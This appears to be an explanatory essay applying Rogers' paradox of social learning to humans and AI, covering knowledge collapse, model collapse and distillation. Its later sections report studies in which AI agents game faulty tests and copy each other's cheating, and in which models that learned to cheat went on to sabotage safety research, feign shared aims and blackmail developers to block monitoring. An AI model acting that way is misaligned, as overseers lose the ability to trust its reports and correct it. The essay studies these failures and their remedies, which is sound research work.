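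In a second version, agents first learned how to learn from a demonstrator that made deliberate mistakes, then faced new tasks. On the digit task, agents that had trained with a very accurate demonstrator improved less over later generations. Cook and colleagues think these agents relied on the demonstrator too heavily and explored too little. Agents that had trained with a very inaccurate demonstrator never learned to make good use of others. The best demonstrator was fairly good but sometimes wrong, which gave agents a reason both to watch it and to check what it did.

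### What happens when the expert leaves

Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) studied the same danger of relying too heavily on an expert in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*. Their simulated agents searched for rewards in a small maze, with an expert present for the first ten rounds and absent for the next ten. Some agents favoured moves towards the expert's position. Others raised the value they assigned to the expert's moves.

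While the expert was there, every kind of copier did better than the agents that learned alone. After it left, the result depended on what else the agents had learned. Agents that had followed the expert and learned only which moves led to reward did worse than similar agents that had never had an expert. The agents that had followed the expert knew its routes but little about the rest of the maze.

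Agents that followed the expert while building a map of the maze kept improving and eventually did best. They could use the map to plan new routes. Agents that copied the expert's values did well with or without a map. When Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the rewards, the agents with maps recovered, but the performance of the followers without maps collapsed again.

The comparison with solo learners is uneven because the expert had already trained for 120 rounds in the same maze. But Keßler and colleagues put the copiers at a disadvantage by tuning most of their settings for the ten rounds with the expert, while tuning the solo learners' settings for all twenty. Part of the collapse may therefore come from settings that worked well only while the copiers had an expert to follow.

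## What happens when people and AI systems copy one another?

The simulated agents in the maze copied an expert that had explored the maze for itself. Someone who asks a language model for advice is copying a system that learned much from people, and what that person writes afterwards may help train the next model. Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt and Ilia Sucholutsky study this loop in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, a 2025 preprint that a Royal Society journal published in 2026.

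### An AI as good as the average person

The simulation has 1,000 people in a world where only one behaviour is right at a time, and the right behaviour changes in one time step in a hundred. Someone who tries to learn it alone succeeds 66% of the time, and a deduction for effort lowers this to 62.7%. Copying another person takes no effort, and works if that person was right and the right behaviour hasn't changed since. People who behave correctly have a 93% chance of surviving to the next step, compared with 85% for everyone else. Newcomers replace those who die, and usually learn the same way as the survivors.

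Collins and colleagues then add an AI that anyone can copy without effort. After each step, it updates to match the average behavior of the whole population, so if 70% of people behave correctly, the AI gives the right answer 70% of the time.

Without any copying, the population's collective understanding is 0.58, the 62.7% success rate multiplied by the 93% survival rate. It is still 0.58 with the AI, even if copying other people becomes harder or less reliable and the AI therefore becomes more attractive.

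An AI that matches the population's average is exactly as reliable as a randomly chosen person, so it gives people another way to copy but no new information. People switch to copying until it works no better than learning alone, which is the same equilibrium as in Rogers' model.

### Deciding whether to ask, and checking the answer

Collins and colleagues tested a version of the common advice that people should use AI only where it is likely to do better than they would. They made the AI unavailable whenever it was less likely to be right than a person learning alone. People relied on it much less, but collective understanding stayed the same.

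The rule keeps people away from a bad AI, but it can't make the AI better than the people it copies. Suppose the world has just changed and everyone learns alone, so that about 63% find the right behaviour. The AI's success rate is then also about 63%, and choosing between two equally good options gains nothing.

Checking the answer works better because it uses information about that particular answer. Suppose people are critical social learners, who copy the AI first and try for themselves if the copy fails. If the AI and a person learning alone each have a 63% chance of being right, 86% of people succeed. The AI then copies people, which raises its own accuracy to 86% and passes the benefit of their checks on to everyone else. In the next step, 95% of people succeed if the world stays the same.

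In the simulations, checking raised collective understanding when the world changed in 1%, 10% or 50% of steps, although it helped less when change was very fast. Collins and colleagues assume that people can always tell whether an answer worked.

### When the AI or its users change

Real developers can't retrain a model after every change in the world. If people check the AI's answers, developers could save money by updating it less often, which does little harm up to a point. Beyond that point, collective understanding falls, especially in a fast-changing world. Collins and colleagues suggest that developers could also concentrate on surprising changes. For example, they might update a model after snow in Boston in June, but would gain little from doing so after snow in January.

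In another version of the model, the AI also learns by its own trial and error. If this takes few resources and usually succeeds, collective understanding rises substantially, even if people don't check the AI's answers, because the AI adds information that nobody in the population had. But if its attempts take few resources and often fail, the AI makes many of them and spreads the mistakes, so people do worse unless they check its answers.

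Using AI may make people worse at learning alone. In one version of the simulation, each use multiplies a person's chance of succeeding alone by 0.9, so after seven uses it is less than half what it was. Even a population that checks the AI's answers then has a lower collective understanding, because people are less able to find the right behaviour when the AI is wrong. When people could also copy each other, which carried a penalty but didn't reduce their skill, they gradually moved away from the AI and understanding stayed high. Phasing out the AI also let a population recover. However, the 0.9 is an assumption, and the AI in the simulation can't teach people anything that makes them better learners.

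### Choosing between several AI systems

*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extends the simulation to three AI systems. The first copies people who copied in the previous step, the second copies people who learned alone, and the third copies everyone. People also differ in how well they learn alone.

When copiers chose at random which person or AI to copy, the population scored 0.578, almost the same as before. Bhatt and colleagues then added an orchestrator, a program that tracks how well each person and each way of learning is likely to do, and tells each person how to learn and from whom. The score rose to 0.926, even though people could copy only near neighbours and one AI was always unavailable. If the score means the same as in the original simulation, where the maximum is 0.93, nearly everyone was behaving correctly.

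This seems to contradict the finding that choosing beforehand doesn't help. The results probably differ because the earlier rule compared learning alone with learning from one AI that was no better than average, while the orchestrator could direct people to whoever was doing best. The orchestrator needs reliable feedback to identify them, so somebody still has to check what works.

In an experiment with 80 participants, real people were not very good at choosing when to delegate maths questions. Each right answer earned 10 points. Participants could hand a question to a language model for 3 points or to a simulated person for 7, but then had to accept the answer.

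| Condition | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No help available (separate pilot study) | 60% |
| Participants decide when to hand over a question | 58% |
| A program suggests when to hand it over | 61% |
| As above, but a mistake forces them to hand over the next question of that type | 65.2% |

The model was worse than the average person at elementary maths (62% against 80%) and better only at college maths (51% against 44%). The differences between conditions are small for a study of this size. But participants who chose without suggestions did better when they could overrule the answer they received, which fits the simulations.

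### Who still finds things out?

Nam Le's *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* gives a formula for working out who will still do the work that keeps an AI accurate when anyone can ask it. In the model, people who find out a fact for themselves are always right, but the effort uses up a share c of what the fact is worth. People who ask the AI spend almost no effort and are right with probability a. Both groups write down what they believe, and their writing trains the next AI.

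People switch between asking the AI and finding out for themselves, depending on which benefits them more. The mix settles only when the two are equally worthwhile, which happens when a = 1 − c, where a is the AI's accuracy and c is the effort of finding out as a fraction of the fact's value. If that effort offsets 30% of the value, the AI ends up 70% accurate. A more accurate AI would lead more people to ask it instead of finding out for themselves, and the next AI would then learn from more outdated text.

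Let u be the chance that a fact changes between one AI and the next, and let f be the share of the training text that comes from people who found out for themselves. If the AI copies text without mistakes, its accuracy settles where:

a = (1 − u)(f + (1 − f)a)

Setting a to 1 − c and solving for f gives:

f = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

When c is 30% and 5% of facts change between releases, f is 12%. If AI systems write 30% of the training text, about 18% of people have to keep finding things out to supply that 12%. If AI systems write 60%, 31% of people have to.

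In Le's simulation, an AI still ended up 70% accurate when it gave the most common answer in its training text instead of reproducing every answer in proportion, and it needed 32% of its text to be fresh. After a fact changes, such an AI keeps giving the old answer until the new one is in the majority.

Checking answers helps here too, raising the average payoff from 0.70 to 0.93 if each check uses up 5% of a fact's value. Some people still ask the AI without checking, because the checkers have made it reliable enough. In this example, checking stops being worthwhile once it uses up more than 21% of the value.

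The paradox also weakens if people differ in how hard they find learning. A plumber, for example, can trace a leak far more easily than most customers. When Le varied this difficulty evenly between zero and 60%, with AI systems writing 30% of the text, accuracy settled at 81% and the average payoff at 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI. People who found learning easy kept doing it and were no worse off, while those who found it hardest gained the most. Real people differ in this way, so Rogers' result is probably too pessimistic a forecast for AI, at least when someone's decision to ask does no direct harm to anyone else. Le has not tested these predictions on real users.

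### When general knowledge runs out

Copying can't make Rogers' snerdwumps worse off in the long run, because any of them can still work out the right behaviour alone. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study a case where people can't do this. Good decisions in their model need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case has no value in the model without general knowledge.

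People who solve a problem for themselves can also learn something useful to others, as when a programmer tracks down a rare bug in their own system. But the programmer does the work mainly to fix that system, and each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own decisions.

The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X, which is higher when people's beliefs are closer to the truth. From one generation to the next, it changes like this:

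1/X(next) = 1/(X + gE) + d

Here E is everyone's total effort to learn, g is how much general knowledge that effort produces, and d is how much the world changes. If nobody tries to learn, 1/X grows by d every generation and the precision X shrinks towards zero. If d is 0.1, for example, a precision of 5 falls to about 0.8 in ten generations.

The AI gives people advice about their particular cases. This makes their own learning less valuable, so they learn less, and general knowledge declines as a side effect. That decline makes learning about their own cases even less worthwhile.

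What happens next depends on how much people reduce their learning effort when its benefit falls. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in the benefit reduces effort by about a third. Below this threshold, better AI advice lowers general knowledge, but some always remains as long as the AI's accuracy is finite. Above it, a community whose general knowledge falls below a tipping point loses all of it. Better AI advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community loses its general knowledge, however much it had at first. Such a collapse requires a high elasticity. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary of the model, cites professions with mandatory training as places where learning would respond less.

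In the model, people are better off with AI advice than with none if its accuracy is moderate and not above the best level, but very accurate advice makes them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who adds random errors to the advice. In the best policy they find, the regulator first withholds the advice completely until general knowledge has recovered, then permanently limits its accuracy.

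Deliberately limiting AI accuracy would be hard to get right. When a very large community shares its knowledge and collapse is possible, the model's formulas put the best level of accuracy at more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator would have to set accuracy close to the point of collapse without knowing exactly where that point was. Deliberately giving patients worse medical advice would also be difficult to defend. Helping people pool what they learn, for example through public forums and open repositories, looks more attractive because in the model it raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

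The most doubtful assumption is that AI advice contains no general knowledge of its own. A medical AI can recommend a treatment without the patient or doctor knowing how the disease works, and AI systems now prove theorems that no person had proved. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include AI systems that add to general knowledge. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it unless the AI's own discoveries also increase.

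### When AI users make others worse off

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) presents a model in which the harm falls on other people more directly. People work in pairs and share the benefit equally. Each person can do their part, hand it to an AI or do nothing.

The effect is easiest to see in a numerical example. If both people do the work themselves, each receives a benefit of 4.5 at a cost of 2, which leaves 2.5. Using AI costs only 1.5 and produces equally good work at first, so the first person to use it gets 3. But the AI gets worse as more people use it, because it increasingly trains on its own output. If its work loses up to 2 units of value, the population settles with half of its members using AI, and everyone gets 2.25. If it loses only up to 0.4, everyone uses AI and gets 2.6.

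AI users in the first case resemble Rogers' thieves more than his imitators, because their poorer work reduces what their partners receive. Baumann and colleagues prove that people in this model always end up worse off if some use AI while others keep working by hand. They find the opposite for tasks that nobody would bother to do without AI, such as transcribing recordings. People who get into the habit of using AI for these tasks could start using it for tasks where it does harm.

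The proof depends on AI work never being better than human work, which is no longer true for many tasks. It also depends on AI getting worse as people use it more, and developers can do a lot to prevent that.

AI could also slow down cumulative culture by making people's work more alike. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, start from Henrich's model, in which everyone learns from the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, and progress depends on the few that are better. If a typical copy falls short by α, and β measures how much copies vary, the best of N learners improves on the previous best by about:

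β(log N + 0.58) − α

With 100 people, α at 4 and β at 1, the best skill rises by about 1.2 per generation. Zhong and colleagues assume that α and β both halve when people let AI produce most of their work. The typical person then does better, but progress also halves, to 0.6. If people only ask AI for suggestions, α falls by 20% and β by 5%, and progress rises to 1.7.

Letting AI do the work still spreads, because people imitate whoever is doing well now. In the simulations, populations that used AI only for suggestions fell behind at first and overtook the others after 18 generations. Competition between fairly separate groups could favour using AI only for suggestions. The size of these effects comes from the assumed reductions, so the model is more useful for showing how progress could slow than for predicting whether it will.

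### Are people still sharing what they learn?

The most striking evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives question counts from the site's own data.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
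| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The number had fallen by 39% in the six years before 2023, so AI can't be the only cause. Many users had complained about hostile moderation. But the number fell by another 92% in the three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research that found activity dropped by 25% in the first six months, with the largest drops in the most widely used programming languages.

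A smaller site for developers who use the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum shows why the cause is hard to establish. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that the number of questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But the site's experts had begun to leave earlier. Its highest-rated users wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022.

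Asking a question is a way of copying, so a drop in questions need not mean that fewer people are finding things out for themselves. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to sort a list has switched from copying people to copying an AI, and the public loses almost nothing. Early on, such switching accounted for much of the drop. A study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, found that questions on familiar combinations of topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, while those on new combinations rose by 3.9%. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7% within three years.

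That pattern can't have lasted. Sharma and Li's figures imply that before ChatGPT, programmers asked about 43,000 questions a month on new combinations of topics. In July 2026, they asked 1,442 questions in total. Even if all of these were on new combinations, that is a fall of more than 96%. Programmers and their AI tools surely still solve new problems, but they no longer record many of the solutions where everyone can read them. This loss of shared knowledge is close to what Acemoglu and colleagues fear, although it doesn't show that people know less.

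Other communities have declined less. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) looks at Reddit communities whose questions an AI could answer directly, and rules out a fall in help-seeking of more than 3.4%. Its main comparison ends before the summer of 2023, when many communities restricted posting in protest at Reddit's new prices for access to its data, so it gives little evidence about the much better models that came later. People may also go to Reddit for company and personal experience, which an AI can't provide as easily as a line of code.

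### Models that train on other models' output

As AI systems write more of the text on the internet, later models increasingly copy earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, found that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose knowledge, a process called model collapse.

When AI models learn from other models' output, rare knowledge is lost first. Suppose a model writes 30,000 words, choosing each word about as often as it occurred in its training text. A word that occurred once per 30,000 words of that text has a 37% chance of not appearing in the output. If the next model trains only on this output, it can't learn the missing word, and neither can later models trained the same way.

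Le tested this with very simple models that first trained on part of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations of training only on the previous model's output, the models kept 20% of the rare words. They kept 49% when a tenth of each generation's text came from the original book, and 86% when half did. Keeping all earlier text and adding to it preserved every rare word, in line with earlier research.

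A small pretrained language model lost knowledge more slowly because each generation started from the same pretraining. After ten generations without fresh text, its training data still contained 59% of the rare words, but the model had become much worse at predicting human writing.

Rogers' paradox requires a changing world, but in the cases above the world stays the same and the copies are just imperfect. To add change, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and had some of them move between generations. Each new model trained on a mixture of 30% current text and 70% output from the previous model. Some series of models restarted from the same pretrained model each time, while others continued from the last one. The table shows the share of current addresses the models got right, with outdated answers in brackets.

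| People who move each generation | Only current text | 30% current, restart | 30% current, continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) |
| 10% | 53% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) |
| 40% | 53% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) |

Models that continued from the previous one did best when nobody moved, because each generation added to what the last had learned. When many people moved, these models gave far more outdated answers. They still got more addresses right than models that restarted, but by a smaller margin.

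Developers can also choose which outputs to train on, and some ways of choosing make collapse worse. When Le kept only the half of the pretrained model's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5% of rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half. Such a filter favours whatever is already common. A filter that tests answers against the world instead brings in new information. Le did not test one, but cites research in which checking model output prevents collapse, though only as far as the quality of the check allows. DeepSeek did something similar when it fine-tuned R1 on answers that had passed a check.

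Developers can therefore avoid the danger seen in the experiments with no fresh text. Many of the strongest models were trained partly on the output of earlier models, and models have kept improving. The risk is probably greater for facts that nobody checks and few people still write about.

### Copying a rival's model

Distillation lets one AI company benefit from another's expensive trial and error. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions show how large the benefit can be. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a rival that collected enough good answers could do the same. Some copying is unplanned, as when DeepSeek's pretraining text turned out to contain many answers from OpenAI's models.

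A company that only distils depends on others to explore, like an imitator among snerdwumps. But unlike a snerdwump, which loses nothing when others copy it, an AI company may lose customers. Suppose a new training method costs $500 million to develop and earns $100 million a month until rivals copy it. With a one-year lead, the company makes a $700 million profit. With a three-month lead, it loses $200 million and would have done better to wait for someone else to develop the method. Copying could therefore reduce total exploration, even though each copy saves money and gives more people access to a good model.

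Unlike snerdwumps, companies have some control over who copies them. They can show users a model's answers but hide its reasoning, limit how many answers one customer can collect, or keep their best model for internal use. These measures protect the reward for exploring but also slow the spread of discoveries, as Venice's restrictions on its glassmakers did.

Distillation also doesn't have to end in free-riding. A company that distils a rival's model and then improves the copy with its own reinforcement learning is a refiner. If it publishes the result, the rival can copy the improvements.

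## What if success cannot be checked?

Rogers thought his model was probably a poor guide to social behaviour. In the model, a behaviour works equally well however many others adopt it. That may be true of farming or foraging techniques, but the benefit of being trusting or aggressive usually depends on how other people behave.

Some social behaviour works only because others do the same. Driving on the left is correct in Britain and dangerous in France, and no driver needs to test this by trial and error. Copying such a convention becomes more useful as more people copy it, whereas imitation in Rogers' model becomes less useful as imitators become more common.

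In other cases, one person succeeds by making someone else worse off. Suppose two farmers share an irrigation ditch. Each day's work on it benefits both farmers by 3, but the one who does the work loses 4. If both work, each gains 2. But each farmer is better off by 1 staying at home, whatever the other does. If both learn from their own results, both will end up staying at home and gaining nothing. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues describe the same danger when two learners each try to maximise their own success, in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022).

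Copying whoever does best may not help either. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* points out that free-riders do better than contributors, so cooperation may never take hold among people who simply imitate the most successful. The farmers in this example can measure their own gains, but they still lose out because each farmer's own gain doesn't measure what is good for both.

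### Learning to play Diplomacy with people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players can make little progress without supporting each other's moves. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to work out each other's intentions from the moves alone.

An early program called DORA learned the game much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, by playing against itself from a random start. It became better than people at a two-player version. In the full game, it played well with copies of itself but badly with anyone else.

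Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that when two players have directly opposed interests, self-play can find a strategy that won't lose on average against any opponent. But when players need partners, there are many possible conventions for cooperating, and people use only a few. For example, a program that taught itself a cooperative game with free conversation would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

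A program called DNVI began by imitating people, but its moves became less and less like theirs as it played against itself. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used a KL penalty throughout the training of their own program, Diplodocus, to keep its play close to that of a model imitating human players.

On each turn, Diplodocus predicts the likely moves of all seven players, assuming that some stick to human habits more than others. To do this, it varies β, the size of the penalty, between 0.1 and 0.0001. At 0.1, a move that raises a player's expected score by one percentage point has odds only about 10% higher than in human play. At 0.0001, the same gain outweighs almost any habit. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own moves at 0.0001, so it departs from human habits when it finds a better move, even though it predicts that the others will play more or less like people.

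Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in 200 games, each with one program and six people. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one. The seven scores in each game add up to 100%, so the average score is about 14%.

| Program | Training | Score among other programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Imitation, then self-play with no penalty | 15% | not tested |
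| BRBot | RL against a fixed imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a KL penalty | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some players | 29% | 26% |

Each program played only 50 games with people, and the standard errors are 3 to 4 points. The lead over DORA is probably real, but the lead over BRBot in these games could be luck. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove Diplodocus better than the best human players. Three experts judged the games without knowing which player was which, and each named one of the two Diplodocus programs as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

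DORA had an exact check on its success, since the rules determine every player's score. But in training, the score measured only how well DORA did among copies of itself.

### What the solutions to the paradox assume

Learners often have much less information than a score would give them. The critical and conditional learners that Enquist and colleagues proposed both need a way to evaluate a solution before accepting it, which Ehn and Laland call an "adaptive filter". Ehn and Laland's model leaves out the time or effort this evaluation takes.

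A refiner also needs a filter to tell improvements from changes for the worse. Without a reliable one, copying can backfire, as it did for the critical learners who missed nine in ten failures.

Someone who copies a colleague's way of clearing a paper jam sees at once whether it worked, but a young doctor who copies a colleague's way of breaking bad news may never find out whether it was the kindest way, and two good doctors may disagree about it. Giving AI human values raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that research on this problem rarely tries to define those values, which makes it hard to say when the research has succeeded.

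When success cannot be checked, developers usually use a reward model trained on people's rankings of answers. But a reward model starts from a pretrained model and keeps some of that model's tendencies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models and found that their values differed depending on which pretrained model they came from. In further experiments, the effect persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of the human rankings. Training against a reward model therefore partly means checking one model's copied tendencies against another's.

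### When cheating earns the reward

A wrong check can do more harm in RL than in the evolutionary models. The learners in the earlier calculation missed failures at random, while RL makes any behaviour that passes the check more common.

Suppose a programming model works honestly in 99% of its attempts and passes the tests in 30% of those. In the other 1%, it cheats and always passes. If it can't get any better at honest work, the formula for the KL penalty implies that after training it will cheat in 14% of its attempts at β = 0.25 and in 92% at β = 0.1.

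Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the check. Anthropic studied its wider effects in 2025. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people, try to sabotage safety research, and pretend to share their developers' aims. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) adds that this misbehaviour occurred in some evaluations and that certain remedies reduced it.

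The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misconduct did not follow.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. They gave the model hints about how to cheat, and in the runs where it learned to, it was cheating nearly every time by the end. They then measured misconduct in other situations, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than those that hadn't. With inoculation prompting, models that cheated misbehaved about as much in these situations as models that never cheated.

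Another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so the remedy is less certain than the harm.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before RL. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

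### Agents that copy each other's cheating

An AI agent can also pick up cheating from other agents, without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified.

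Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could see what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. After a warning from an honest teammate, 82% cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had not.

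Vaid considers whether the agents take acceptance as permission or simply learn a method that works. Agents working alone had no cheat to copy, yet they cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, which supports the first explanation. But agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, which supports the second.

The cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the next problem, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of this difference disappeared.

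Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary use.

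### Does staying close to human behaviour help?

If developers don't trust the check, they can strengthen the KL penalty to keep the model closer to what it copied from people. But the penalty depends on how rare a behaviour was in the prior, regardless of whether the behaviour is good or bad. If a cheat and a good new method both start with a probability of 1% and earn the same reward, training makes them equally common.

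*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes this problem for penalties that keep an agent close to a known safe policy. If the best behaviour is very different from the safe policy, a penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking also prevents real improvement. Often no single penalty strength could prevent the hacking and still allow the improvement.

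Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, doubt that even a fairly strong penalty is safe, because it ties the model to an imitation of people and not to people themselves. An imitator learns to give a reasonable probability to everything people do. Training does much less to rule out things people would never do, especially in situations it never covered, so the imitator may give them a small probability that RL can then make large.

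Their proof is about an ideal imitator that weighs every possible account of how people behave and prefers simpler ones. For any account that fits the evidence so far, another predicts the same behaviour until something happens for the first time, and after that predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. Until then, the imitator has no evidence to tell the two apart, so it has to give some weight to both.

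Suppose the second account takes 20 more bits to write down. The ideal imitator then gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. After the event, an RL agent could follow the second account indefinitely with a total KL divergence of at most about 14 nats. Most of this would accrue at the start, because the imitator would soon assign the new behaviour a high probability. More human data hardly helps, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest event yet to occur gets more complex only extremely slowly as the record grows.

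They tested part of the argument with an open model, Mixtral. An RL agent based on it played a teacher chatting with a student, and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's KL divergence from the original model could total at most 10 or 20 over the conversation.

With a KL limit of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, after which the original model also predicted more empty messages. With a limit of 10, the teacher did this only some of the time. Another model, GPT-3.5, rated the original teacher's conversations above those of the two trained versions in 85% and 89% of comparisons.

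A KL of 10 corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the agent was much further from real people than from the model that imitated them.

Cohen and colleagues accept that this doesn't confirm their theory, because no real model is an ideal imitator and both the model and the training were too weak to behave exactly as the theory predicts. It is also a single experiment with a crude reward. But it shows that a small average penalty per token can be misleading. In longer conversations, the same total penalty was spread over more tokens, yet the teacher was silent at least as often as in shorter ones.

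Their alternative is an imitator that considers several plausible accounts of human behaviour and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three accounts assign an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, the imitator never takes it. Where the accounts differ, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

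Such an agent resembles a conditional learner, but it asks for help when it is unsure, so it doesn't need to know whether it has failed. The students in the rabbit game did something similar when they copied others because their own clue was weak. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to build this imitator, and they admitted that it could limit an AI in areas where AI might far outperform people.

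More recently, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a KL penalty to keep a model close to its default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no special instructions. That persona is mostly a product of fine-tuning, so staying close to it is different from staying close to human text in general. In the paper's RL experiments, the penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept the gains in accuracy. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether such a penalty would hold in situations unlike any in training, which is what worries Cohen and colleagues.

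### Vices and norms in human text

Human text records fraud, cruelty and flattery as well as kindness, and a model that predicts it well has to learn about all of them. Cohen and colleagues trust their human demonstrators only to avoid particular disasters, not to behave well in every way. Vaid cites research in which language models reproduce people's tendency to conform, which may be one reason the agents followed their teammates. Keeping a model close to human behaviour would preserve bad habits along with the good ones.

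But human text also contains norms that developers never put into a reward. A test suite rewards a program for giving the right outputs, but it usually doesn't check whether the programmer lied to the customer or wrote code that no one else can maintain. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes rewards as simplified versions of human values that lose information and can be exploited. A model trained on a great deal of text about how people treat each other has at least been exposed to some of what the reward leaves out.

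Inoculation prompting offers some evidence that these norms influence a model. Models earned reward for the same cheating whether or not the prompt called it acceptable, but they behaved differently afterwards. Since the reward was the same in both cases, the models had probably learned the difference between acceptable and unacceptable cheating before RL began. That knowledge may have made things worse when the prompt didn't call the cheating acceptable. If human text links cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, a model that learns to cheat may learn some of those too.

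*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that current training can't instil norms because it rewards only what somebody records and scores. If checks miss some violations, a model that breaks a rule whenever nobody will notice can get more reward than one that always follows it. It also argues that demonstrations and documents explaining the norms don't solve this, because they too leave out conduct that nobody noticed.

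That is a good objection to demonstrations, which usually show only finished work. It seems less convincing for pretraining text, because novels, diaries and confessions often describe what people did when they thought they were alone and how they felt about it later.

It is harder to tell whether a model has adopted a norm or has only learned to talk about it. When questioned, Jose and Stastny's model defended its new view of cheating, and a developer who stopped there would have thought the documents had worked. Only further training and behavioural tests showed that they hadn't.
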